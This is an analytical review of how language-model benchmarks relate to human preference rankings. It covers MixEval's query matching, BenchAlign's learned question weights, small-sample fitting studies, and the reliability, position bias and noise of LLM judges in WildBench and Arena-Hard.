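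Difficult questions tend to come from certain subjects, so drawing by difficulty alone would change the mix of topics. The procedure therefore rejects a question if adding it would make the distance between the selected set and MixEval as a whole exceed a fixed limit τ. The limit seems to have kept the mix fairly close to MixEval's. TriviaQA's share fell from 31.2% to 26.6%, while MMLU's rose from 21.4% to 23.1% and DROP's from 12.4% to 16.7%. Arena-Hard's selection by seven qualities has no comparable limit.

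MixEval-Hard spreads scores further apart than MixEval, but it has fewer questions. GPT-4o led Yi-Large by 3.5 points on MixEval (87.9 to 84.4) and by 7.9 points on MixEval-Hard (64.7 to 56.8). If we treat the answers as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 0.8 points on MixEval and 2.2 on MixEval-Hard, so the lead is 4.5 standard errors on the full test and 3.6 on the hard one. The 1,000 hard questions separate these two models about as well as 2,600 ordinary ones would, but the full test has 4,000, so running all of it gives a clearer result.

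Selecting for difficulty also selects for mistakes in the answer key, because nearly every model loses the point on a question whose official answer is wrong. One MMLU question in MixEval asks how many men Elizabeth Taylor divorced. The official answer is seven, but one of her seven husbands died in a plane crash while they were married. Two models answered six and were marked wrong. Ni and colleagues found only a few such errors and consider them negligible, but even a few could matter more in the hard set. If 2% of the 4,000 questions had a wrong key, those 80 questions could make up as much as 8% of MixEval-Hard.

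The selection also favors questions that a particular group of models got wrong. A model from outside that group faces a slightly easier test, because its own mistakes had no influence on the selection. On the MixEval leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after the June 2024 version, scored 68.05 on MixEval-Hard, compared with 63.5 for Claude 3 Opus. It also led on the full test, by 89.9 to 88.1, so it was probably the better model, but the selection may have enlarged the gap on the hard set.

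### Testing whether the matching helps

MixEval's ranking of models correlates at 0.93 with arena ratings, and MixEval-Hard's at 0.96. To test whether the matching is responsible, Ni and colleagues compared MixEval with two simpler mixtures of the same benchmarks. One takes an equal number of questions from each benchmark. The other keeps each benchmark's share in MixEval but picks the questions at random.

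Both mixtures agreed with the arena much less than MixEval did, and the second was hardly better than the first. The gain therefore comes from which TriviaQA questions the procedure picks, and knowing only that 31% of the questions should come from TriviaQA is of little use.

A second comparison looks at the benchmarks one at a time. Ni and colleagues calculated how well each of the ten largest components of MixEval correlates with arena ratings, first for the original benchmark and then for only those of its questions that the matching selected:

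| Benchmark | Original | Matched questions only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| MMLU | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| DROP | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| HellaSwag | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| BoolQ | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| AGIEval | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| SIQA | −0.17 | 0.60 |
| PIQA | 0.35 | 0.78 |

All ten improve, some greatly. But the two columns differ in more than the choice of questions. The original scores come from public leaderboards run by other groups, while Ni and colleagues tested models on the matched questions with their own prompts and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to read the answers. The two columns may also cover different sets of models.

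SIQA is the most suspicious case because its original correlation is negative, so models people liked more tended to do slightly worse on its questions about social situations. A fault in how the leaderboard parsed chat models' answers would explain this at least as well as a poor choice of questions. A fair comparison would run the same models, with the same prompts and answer parser, on the matched questions and on an equally large random sample from the same benchmark.

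The comparison with the two simpler mixtures is probably the better evidence that matching helps, because anyone who samples individual questions has to grade the answers.

### Why similar topics are not the whole explanation

MixEval is based on the idea that a test on the subjects people ask about will rank models as people do. Covering many subjects seems to help. Ni and colleagues examined 13 general benchmarks and eight that cover a single field. Ten of the general benchmarks had a correlation above 0.5 with arena ratings, but only one of the single-field benchmarks did.

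However, several other results do not fit this idea. BoolQ consists of questions that people typed into a search engine, and its topics are close to those of the web queries, yet its original correlation is only 0.37. GSM8K contains only school mathematics problems, yet its correlation is 0.78. ARC, a set of school science questions, has an easy part and a challenging part on similar topics, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.85. The programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP have correlations of only 0.44 and 0.28, even though programming is a major subject on Arena.

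Wider topic coverage does not fully explain why the matched part of each benchmark predicts arena ratings better than the whole. The matched part of TriviaQA does so despite covering fewer topics. Ni and colleagues conclude that other properties of the questions also matter, and suggest difficulty as one.

Difficulty would explain the difference between the two halves of ARC. Guessing may also help explain the contrast between BoolQ and GSM8K. A model that guesses gets about half of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions right but almost never solves a GSM8K problem. This leaves less room on BoolQ for good models to stand out. BoolQ's 0.37 also comes from an outside leaderboard, so differences in scoring may account for part of the contrast.

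MixEval's web queries are also less technical than the prompts on Arena, and its test contains hardly any programming. It still predicts arena ratings well, which suggests that similar topics are not the most important factor. This is probably because a model that is good at one kind of difficult question tends to be good at others. MixEval may largely be measuring this general ability with a broad and well-chosen set of questions.

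A direct test would match the same pool of test questions separately to web queries, arena prompts, and something irrelevant, such as patent titles. If the patent titles produced nearly as good a ranking, the topics of real queries would matter little. BenchAlign avoids the issue by learning each test question's weight from preferences, regardless of topic.

### What a test with short answers leaves out

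Ni (2024), in *Don't Build Random Evals*, describes an evaluation as an efficient proxy for how well a model will do in real use. MixEval is a proxy for only part of that use. When Ni and colleagues estimated the cost of running different suites, they assumed answers of 20 tokens for tests with known answers and 329 tokens for open-ended ones. A 20-token answer is long enough for a name, a number or a letter, but too short to show whether a model writes well, uses the right tone, or follows a long request to the end.

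WildBench includes a request for a long, poetic essay on the G20 summit. MixEval might match that request to a question about which countries belong to the G20. A model could answer the question correctly and still write a dull, 600-word essay when given the original request.

This may have mattered for at least one pair of models on the May 2024 leaderboard. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5-Turbo both scored 79.7 on MixEval and were 0.2 points apart on MixEval-Hard. Their arena ratings were 1178 and 1102, so people would choose Haiku in about 61% of decided votes. Neither test picked up what they liked better about Haiku. MixEval also put Qwen1.5-32B-Chat six points ahead of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while the arena rated the Llama model 27 points higher. MixEval-Hard ranked this pair in the same order as the arena.

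Another experiment points to the same gap. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Ni and colleagues tested both versions of many models on MixEval and found a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of scores. They took this as a sign that the first stage of training may influence human preferences more than the second. A simpler explanation is that the second stage mainly changes how a model responds, which MixEval does not score, so the scores would hardly change even if people cared a great deal about how models respond.

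This makes MixEval more suitable for comparing base models than for comparing two versions of an assistant that differ in style. The same limitation also prevents a model from raising its score with longer answers, flattery or attractive formatting.

### MixEval-X: images, sound, video and actions

Ni, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval-X*, extended the approach to eight combinations of input and output. They used the same detector to find web queries that involve pictures, video, audio or actions. Only some of these tasks have public tests with known answers, so the suite treats three groups of tasks differently:

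| Group | Input and output | Size | Source of the tasks | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Image, video or audio to text | 2,000, 2,000 and 1,000 | Matching to public tests | A small model compares the answer with the known one |
| Generation | Text to image, video or audio | 200 each | Web queries that a language model rewrites | People choose between two results |
| Agent tasks | Text or image to a list of actions | 100 each | Rewritten queries with reference answers | A strong model gives 0 to 10 points |

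The understanding tests also have hard versions, each half as large.

For the understanding tasks, the matching compares only the words of the questions, not the pictures or recordings. Ni and colleagues explain that real questions with their images or recordings are hard to collect, and that no embedding model represents such combinations well enough. They also argue that the words carry much of the information about a task. This seems doubtful for very short questions, and those about images average only 12 tokens. One is "What is the fence meant to block?", and the answer, tennis balls, depends on the photograph. Although matching by words can reproduce the kinds of questions people ask, it can't reproduce the kinds of pictures they ask about.

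Several web queries can have the same test question as their closest match, and MixEval-X keeps the duplicates. Ni and colleagues reason that removing them would make common requests look rarer than they are. But with duplicates, a test with 2,000 entries contains fewer than 2,000 different questions, so its scores are noisier than they would be if every question were different.

MixEval-X also checks for faulty answer keys. Ni and colleagues took the questions that strong models most often got wrong and removed those where most models agreed on an answer that differed from the official one. This would probably catch many faulty keys, but it could also remove a few good questions about popular misconceptions, where all the models make the same mistake.

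Image understanding was the only area with reasonably stable public rankings based on votes. The benchmark's correlation was 98.1% with Vision Arena and 96.3% with the image section of Chatbot Arena. The hard version's correlations were lower, at 94.5% and 95.0%, although greater difficulty had improved the prediction for text.

Generation tasks have no single correct result, and web queries are often too vague to use directly. A language model therefore turns each query into a detailed request and adds a second request to edit the result. In one example from the instructions, the original text is "Eligible artwork. The artwork MUST be of wildlife." The rewritten request describes a quiet forest at dawn and specifies which animals to show and where to place them. The language model thus supplies most of the details, although the topic comes from a real person. Another step checks the task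 for errors.

To grade the results, Ni and colleagues hired hundreds of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of outputs, then fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the votes. Using human graders brings back the cost and delay that the original MixEval was designed to avoid. They also tried using language models to judge the images. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 78% with the workers' rankings but 85% to 95% with one another, which suggests that the models share a bias that adding more judges of the same kind would not fix.

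In the agent tasks, a model reads a description of a situation or sees a picture of it, then lists the actions it would take, chosen from a fixed set, without carrying them out. Strong models draft the reference answers, which are then corrected through automatic checks and sometimes human review. In one task, the model must buy a wrench in a hardware store. The reference answer includes picking up cash before paying, while GPT-4o's plan goes straight from the checkout counter to the transaction. The grading model has to decide whether that omission matters, so the score depends partly on a model's judgment even with a reference answer.

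## Learning the weights of test questions from preferences

Ni and colleagues selected MixEval's questions by topic and only then compared the resulting ranking with arena ratings. BenchAlign, by Gutierrez and colleagues, instead fits the question weights to the preference ranking.

### How BenchAlign fits the weights

BenchAlign represents each model i by a vector xᵢ with one entry per test question: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model's score is the weighted sum of these entries:

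sᵢ = Σₘ wₘ xᵢₘ

An ordinary benchmark gives every question the same weight. BenchAlign starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, summed over all pairs in which the target ranking places model i above model j:

L = Σ log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

A pair adds almost nothing to the loss if model i is far ahead, 0.69 if the two models tie, and roughly the size of the gap if model j is far ahead. The method uses only the order of the models, so it doesn't require data on how strongly people prefer one to another.

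Suppose people prefer model A to model B, although B answers more questions correctly:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Unweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If all weights start at 1, the loss is log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. Each training step raises the weight of question 1, which only A got right, and lowers each of the other two by the same amount. With a step size of 0.5, the first step changes the weights to 1.37, 0.63 and 0.63. A now scores 1.37 and B scores 1.27, which is the right order. A question that both models answered correctly would keep its weight, because it adds the same amount to both scores.

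The loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so training continues. After six steps the weights of questions 2 and 3 are slightly negative, so a correct answer to either lowers a model's score. BenchAlign allows negative weights because a question that mostly the less popular models get right is still informative. In a public benchmark, negative weights would be awkward because a developer could raise a model's score by training it to get those questions wrong.

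One pair of models is also far too little data to learn the weights from. If A guessed the answer to question 1 correctly, the weights now reward luck. The method therefore needs many ranked models.

### Ranking models larger than those used for fitting

Gutierrez and colleagues took their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publishes test results for models that anyone can download. They had complete results for 4,364 models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks, including MATH and a harder version of MMLU. In their most demanding test, they fitted the question weights on 3,852 smaller models and used them to rank 142 models with 70 billion parameters or more.

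They compared BenchAlign with equal weights, with one of the leaderboard's 52 tasks picked at random, and with the single task that best matched the target ranking. They also tried metabench and tinyBenchmarks, two methods that shrink a test to a few questions while preserving its overall score. These are the rank correlations with four of the target rankings, where the name in brackets is the program that supplied the preferences:

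| Method | Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | Helpfulness (GPT-2) | Honesty (ArmoRM) | Verbosity (ArmoRM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.154 | 0.044 | 0.199 | 0.104 |
| Random task | 0.087 | −0.106 | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| Best single task | 0.492 | 0.306 | 0.536 | 0.355 |
| metabench | 0.200 | −0.028 | 0.246 | 0.149 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 0.147 | −0.024 | 0.187 | 0.080 |
| BenchAlign | 0.707 | 0.333 | 0.706 | −0.037 |

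For the first target, BenchAlign puts 78% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 54% for equal weights, which is barely better than chance. For the second helpfulness target, BenchAlign's 0.333 has a margin of error of about 0.14, so it is not clearly better than the best single task. The fitted weights are useless for verbosity.

The results are much better when the held-out models are a random 2% of the whole collection. The two helpfulness correlations rise to 0.895 and 0.800, and the verbosity correlation reaches 0.637. One likely reason is that many models on the leaderboard are modified versions of the same few base models. A random split leaves close relatives of most held-out models in the training data, while a split by size removes many of them.

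The weights may therefore predict the target ranking partly by identifying model families. If descendants of one base model tend to miss a certain geometry problem, and the target ranking favors that family's style, the problem gets a negative weight for reasons unrelated to geometry. In another experiment consistent with this explanation, Gutierrez and colleagues used the models' ranking on physics questions as the target and fitted weights to questions from six other tasks. The questions with the largest weights included a story about where a teacher would look for her gradebook and a request for a rap without certain words, while several geometry problems got weights near zero. A question can thus help predict a ranking without sharing its topic, contrary to the assumption behind MixEval's matching.

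### The preferences came from reward models

ArmoRM and the GPT-2 model, both reward models, replaced human raters in these experiments. They scored each tested model's answers to IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as writing everything in capital letters, and the average scores determined the target ranking. The honesty targets are even further from human opinion, because their reward models were trained on ratings by GPT-4.

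Two reward models meant to measure helpfulness gave correlations of 0.707 and 0.333, so the result seems to depend considerably on the reward model. Gutierrez and colleagues also tried four other reward models, which scored answers to precalculus problems, and the correlations for the largest models ranged from 0.34 to 0.65. These experiments show that question weights can often reproduce a reward model's ranking, but not whether the same weights would predict votes on Arena.

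### How many models and questions the method needs

To find out how much data BenchAlign needs, Gutierrez and colleagues added training models 100 at a time, from smallest to largest. Weights fitted on the first 100, all with under a billion parameters, ranked large models no better than chance. The correlation improved once they included models with one to seven billion parameters, then leveled off. Good results required about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. That is probably more models than any public voting site has ranked, which may be why the experiments relied on reward models.

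The number of questions is easier to reduce. BenchAlign did as well with 1,500 questions preselected using metabench as with all 21,065 (0.677 against 0.674 for models above 13 billion parameters). Using fewer questions reduces the computation needed for each later evaluation, because every new model has to answer all the questions that carry weight. Fitting the weights takes only minutes on one graphics processor.

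Far fewer models could also be enough in principle. In an oracle experiment, Gutierrez and colleagues sorted the models by size, fitted weights on each group of adjacent models, and kept the group that gave the best ranking of the large models. For almost every target, some group of 10 or 20 models did about as well as the whole collection.

This is a weak result, since the best group could be identified only from the answers it was supposed to predict. With thousands of groups to choose from, some will do well by luck. For the GPT-2 target, one of the winning groups of ten models averaged 0.4 billion parameters, and it is hard to see why such small models would be the best guide to models a hundred times larger. An attempt to pick good groups in advance, by model family and generation, failed.

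### Fitting to human ratings of four models

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) used both human ratings and 160 standard benchmarks to evaluate four chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. About 2,100 paid annotators compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 in about 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people rated each comparison on a seven-point scale, which produced 55 human scores per model for different kinds of request.

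Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most human scores. The parts of MMLU on nutrition and sociology had some of the strongest correlations. SIQA, a test of social situations, had some of the weakest, and it had also correlated negatively with arena ratings in MixEval's comparison. This makes it less likely that a fault in one leaderboard's answer parsing caused SIQA's poor result.

Models that did better on most benchmarks had worse scores for safety, adversarial dishonesty and adversarial harmfulness. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into bad behavior, or that safety tests are not very good. Scores for language assistance and open question answering correlated little with most benchmarks.

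With only four models, however, even a high correlation is weak evidence. If two unrelated quantities are normally distributed, every Pearson correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely in a sample of four, so one result in ten exceeds 0.8 by chance. Model size explains the overall pattern, since the four models differ mainly in size and any two things that improve with size will correlate. Chance alone does not explain the pattern, because it would produce about as many negative correlations as positive ones.

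Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted about 150 benchmark weights to three of the models and predicted the human scores of the fourth. The predictions were mostly close. But three models give only three equations for about 150 unknown weights, so infinitely many sets of weights fit them exactly. Many of these sets would also place the 34-billion-parameter model between the 13-billion and 70-billion models from the same family, which is roughly where its human scores fall. Their predictions might differ completely for a model from another company that has broad knowledge but writes badly. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading much into the individual weights or assuming that the predictions carry over to other models.

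They also report that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations between benchmarks and human scores. This follows from the sample size, because four models can never produce more than three dimensions.

### Audio models and a fairer test

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) also uses human preferences, here for voice assistants. Participants held 776 ten-minute conversations with seven assistants and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The assistants' unweighted average scores on 40 audio tasks correlated with these ratings at 0.851.

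To improve on this, Gan and colleagues used ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and a constant b that minimize

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + α Σₘ wₘ²

Here yᵢ is the satisfaction rating of assistant i. The first term measures the prediction errors, and the second penalizes large weights, with α setting the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the solution unique even when there are more weights than models. Unlike BenchAlign's loss, this one depends on how far apart the ratings are.

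With a selected set of 100 questions, the correlation rose to 0.978. This number is inflated because each fit used the ratings of six of the seven assistants, but the correlation was calculated over all seven. For a fairer test, Gan and colleagues fitted the weights on five assistants and predicted which of the other two assistants people preferred, repeating this for all 21 possible pairs. The fitted weights were right for 88.3% of pairs and the unfitted scores for 82.8%, a difference of about one pair in 21.

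Even this gain depended on the choice of questions. The 100 questions came from a clustering method that groups similar questions and keeps one from each group. With 100 questions drawn at random, fitting reduced the share of correct pairs from 83.0% to 75.7%. With only five models to learn from, the regression easily gives weight to questions that matched the ratings by chance.

The three studies differ greatly in how much data stands behind each weight:

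| Study | Source of preferences | Models in each fit | Weights | Models held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez and colleagues | Reward models | 3,852 | 21,065 | 142 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Paid annotators | 3 | About 150 | 1 at a time |
| Gan and colleagues | People who talked to the assistants | 5 | 100 | 2 at a time |

Only one study includes enough models to test its question weights properly, but unlike the smaller studies, it has no human ratings of its models.

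### Combining public tests without fitting

A developer with only a few ranked models may do better to set the weights by hand. *Project MPG* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2024) sorts public tests into three areas: factual recall, sensitivity to social bias, and problem solving. It represents a model's result of k correct answers out of N questions as a beta distribution, Beta(k, N − k), which has mean k/N and is narrower for longer tests. A simulation then draws the same number of simulated answers from every test in an area, combines them into a distribution for that area, and combines the three areas in the same way. The final score has a margin of error and gives each area a third of the weight, however many questions the area contains.

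Nothing in this procedure uses preferences, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with arena ratings, compared with 0.77 for MMLU. When Spangher and colleagues compared the order of the models instead of the raw scores, MMLU alone was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.69 for their method. A raw correlation can be high because a few weak models score far below the rest. With at most 14 models, though, the difference in rank correlation may be noise.

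### Why knowledge questions track preferences at all

As MixEval's results suggested, knowledge questions probably predict votes because both depend on a model's general ability. A larger model trained on more and better data knows more facts and also writes better programs and loses track of long requests less often.

Benchmark results fit this explanation well. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, including the arena rating. Most of the scores were missing, so they looked at subsets with complete scores. In the subset with the most models (42 models on four benchmarks), a single factor explained 90% of the variation. After estimating the missing scores, they found that scores on all 133 benchmarks rose with the main factor. They could predict a model's other scores from its results on five well-chosen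 benchmarks, with a median error of about four points.

Other collections give somewhat lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to one factor. An earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac put the share at 65.6%, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79 if they test the same kind of skill and still 0.68 if they test different kinds.

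A simple model shows how this produces a link with preferences. Let a model's test score be g + u and its appeal to users g + v, where g is general ability, u is whatever else affects the test, and v is whatever else people like or dislike. If the three are independent and u and v have the same variance, the correlation between score and appeal is

Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(u))

If the standard deviation across models is 3 for general ability and 1 for each of u and v, the correlation is 9/10, even though the test measures nothing specific to users' tastes.

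Fitted weights can improve a prediction by reducing u, which means relying less on noisy questions, or by capturing part of v. BenchAlign's gain for large models probably came mostly from v. The methods metabench and tinyBenchmarks, which were designed only to preserve the overall score with fewer questions, did barely better than equal weights.

### When the link should break

The formula implies that the correlation weakens when the models being compared have similar general ability. If the standard deviation of g falls from 3 to 0.5, the correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.2. In BenchAlign's data, for example, the ranking from equally weighted questions had a correlation of 0.50 with ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking on a random tenth of all models, but only 0.15 on the largest models. High correlations between benchmarks also depend partly on differences in general ability. Epoch AI notes in *benchmark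 scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Benchmark scores should also fail to predict satisfaction when people care about something that ability does not determine. The voice assistants GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni both scored 0.575 on the benchmark, but average satisfaction was 4.98 for the first and 4.21 for the second. Gan and colleagues sorted 621 critical comments about all seven assistants. About 43% complained about a robotic way of speaking and 17% about answers that were too long, while only 9% mentioned poor speech recognition.

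More capable models are sometimes worse at the behavior a buyer wants. Safety is the most likely case, given the negative correlations among the Llama 2 models. A model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better, unless its developer trains it to refuse. A benchmark average would then rank models in the wrong order for a buyer who mainly wants a safe one.

Training aimed at particular tests also weakens the link, because it raises u without raising g. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point to earlier work that connects the second factor in benchmark scores with how much a model has been trained on the kind of task being tested. This second factor is small. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it is barely distinguishable from noise and roughly separates models that are good at agent tasks from models that are good at vision and mathematics.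 But when two leading models have nearly equal general ability, a small factor can decide which one scores higher.

Fitted weights are also limited because their information about v comes only from the models in the training data. A new generation of models may combine knowledge and style differently, which would make the old weights misleading. BenchAlign's correlation with the GPT-2 target fell from 0.80 on randomly chosen models to 0.33 on larger ones, even though all of them came from the same leaderboard.

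## Grading open answers with a judge model

The judge model in WildBench and Arena-Hard reads whole answers, so tone, structure and completeness can all count toward a score. The drawback is that every score depends on the model's judgment.

### One WildBench judgment

Take the request for a poetic essay on the G20 summit. Before testing any models, Lin and colleagues prepared a checklist for each task from drafts by GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then reviewed it by hand. Each checklist has five to ten questions. For the essay, they include:

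- Is the essay longer than 1,200 words?
- Is the language beautiful and poetic, with a wide vocabulary?
- Does the essay contain plenty of facts and data about the summit's effects?
- Does it discuss the role of young people?
- Does it refer to ancient Indian history?
- Is it clearly and logically organized?

A program could answer the first question by counting words, but the answer to the second is a matter of taste. The user never asked for clear organization, so the last question reflects the drafting models' standard for a good essay.

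The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, receives the conversation, the answer and the checklist, with an instruction not to limit itself to the checklist. It writes an analysis and lists strengths and weaknesses before giving a score from 1 to 10. A 5 or 6 means a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or missing information, and a 9 or 10 means a perfect one. For example, an elegant 900-word essay might get a 6 because it leaves out Indian history.

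WB-Score, the cheaper of WildBench's two metrics, rescales each score S before averaging:

S′ = (S − 5) × 2

The rescaling turns a 7 into 4, a 5 into 0 and a 3 into −4. The published leaderboard seems to multiply the result by ten again. GPT-4o's 65.3 would then correspond to an average of 8.3 out of 10, and the 6.2 of Gemma-2B, a very small model, to an average of 5.3. Lin and colleagues rescaled the scores to make differences between models clearer, but this enlarges the noise by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

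For the other metric, WB-Reward, the judge sees two answers and the same checklist. It rates the first answer as much better, slightly better, equal, slightly worse or much worse, and has instructions to use ties sparingly.

### How much the checklists help

Lin and colleagues tested the checklists by removing them from the judge's instructions. The Pearson correlation between WB-Score and arena ratings fell from 0.925 to 0.905. This measure compares the scores themselves and not just the order of the models.

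This is weak evidence that checklists help. The paper's main table gives 0.940 for the same metric with checklists, so the two reported figures for that measurement differ by almost as much as the supposed effect of checklists. The table covers only 14 models, so a small change in one model's score could easily move the correlation by 0.02.

The test could also miss a benefit, because a checklist might correct many individual grades without changing the models' averages much. A more direct test would measure how often the judge agrees with human graders on the same answers, with and without the checklist.

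### Arena-Hard's procedure

Arena-Hard has no separate checklists. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the baseline model's, following the same instructions for all 500 prompts:

1. Write your own answer to the prompt.
2. Compare both models' answers with yours and correct any mistakes.
3. Consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, and creative where the task calls for it.
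4. Look for important missing information.
5. Explain your decision and choose one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one answer to "significantly better" for the other.

The judge can check the other answers against its own, but it may not check them carefully. In an example from Li and colleagues, the prompt asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The judge composed a tune, found no significant mistakes in either model's answer, and slightly preferred GPT-4's tune for its more traditional structure. Both tunes are marked as having four beats to the bar, but GPT-4's bars have only two and GPT-3.5-Turbo's have three, an error that a simple program would have caught.

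The judge compares each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, so the 500 prompts produce 1,000 judgments per model. This is meant to offset position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. If a judge always chose the first answer, the two models would each win once per prompt and tie overall.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured this bias in 21 judges from nine providers. The first answer's share of wins differed from one half by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

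The second judgment also reduces noise. Li and colleagues used only one answer order when they compared selected prompts with random ones. With both orders, Arena-Hard's separability rose from 80.5% to 87.4% and its confidence agreement from 84.2% to 90.9%.

### Whether judges follow their criteria

Detailed instructions are useful only if the judge applies them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard with modified instructions. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion mattered for the subject, and gave an overall verdict. For each judge, Feuer and colleagues then fitted the equation

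oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ fᵢⱼ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall verdict in comparison i, fᵢⱼ is the score on criterion j, βⱼ is the weight of that criterion, and εᵢ is whatever the criteria do not explain. They also tried a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores. Even so, a large share of the variation in the verdicts remained unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
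| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges largely fail to follow their instructions. But the instructions told the judges to weigh the criteria differently depending on the subject, while the equation uses the same weights for every prompt. If a judge followed the instructions by giving the most weight to correctness in programming and to style in a poem, the equation would still leave much of the variation unexplained. This mismatch does not easily explain the large gap between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which had the same instructions.

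Scores for most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93, so the judges hardly distinguished between criteria such as completeness and style. Some correlation is natural, because a more capable model tends to be better at both. Conciseness was an exception, but it had little influence on the overall verdicts. This matters for Arena-Hard because its standard judge instructions include an explicit direction to reward concise answers.

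After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Arena-Hard's ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. They argue that the conversion hides the judges' inconsistency. But averaging over hundreds of prompts would produce a similarly close fit if the unexplained variation in the verdicts were mostly random, so the fit does not show that the final ranking is wrong. The judges were also small or old models by 2025 standards, and newer ones may follow criteria better.

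### Grades and comparisons

When a judge grades one answer at a time, as in WB-Score, the grades depend on how strict the judge is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models marked 600 answers as right or wrong. More detailed instructions reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching judges changed it by up to 56.1 points. The judges' accuracy seldom changed much, presumably because a stricter judge accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones.

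A stricter judge that lowered every model's grades equally would not change WildBench's ranking, but WB-Scores from different judges are not comparable.

Individual grades are also imprecise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models grade pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. A single grade had a margin of error of about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the average gap between two competing answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. One grade therefore cannot show which of two similar answers is better.

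The random error matters much less in an average. Yagubyan's margin corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Over WildBench's 1,024 tasks, that contributes only 0.6 / √1024 ≈ 0.02 points to the error of a model's average grade.

Other errors don't shrink this way. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that benchmarks with graded answers have noise floors of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, so they cannot reliably detect smaller improvements. The median published improvement was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements measured on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's floor.

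The study attributes this limit to grading single answers against a rubric, not to using language models, which were more consistent than human experts in a matched comparison. This favors comparing answers directly, as Arena-Hard does, when models are close in quality. But a judge comparing two answers may name a winner even when it would give both the same grade. In Yagubyan's tests, the judges often did this when the answers' average grades were almost identical.

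### Choosing a judge

Lin and colleagues tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges for WildBench. They report that the choice had minimal influence on the ranking, without giving figures, and recommend a single judge to save money. Li and colleagues found much larger differences when they compared Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models with the arena's:

| Judge | Confidence agreement | Separability | Spearman correlation |
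|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 90.9% | 87.4% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 83.7% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 81.6% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 91.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |

All four judges separated more than 80% of the pairs, but Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B put more of them in the wrong order than the other two did, an error that separability does not measure.

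The two findings may be compatible. WildBench's leaderboard covered 40 models, from GPT-4o down to Gemma-2B, and most judges could put such different models in roughly the right order. Its checklists may also help judges agree by directing them to the same features of an answer.

Combining the verdicts of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the best results in Li and colleagues' tests. But these two judges already agreed best with the arena ranking, and the tests scored the combination against that same ranking. A fairer test would choose the judges on one set of models and measure their agreement with the arena on another.

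Adding judges to a panel may not improve it much if the judges are similar. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the grading scale. Five judges from one company therefore provide less evidence than five independent judges would.

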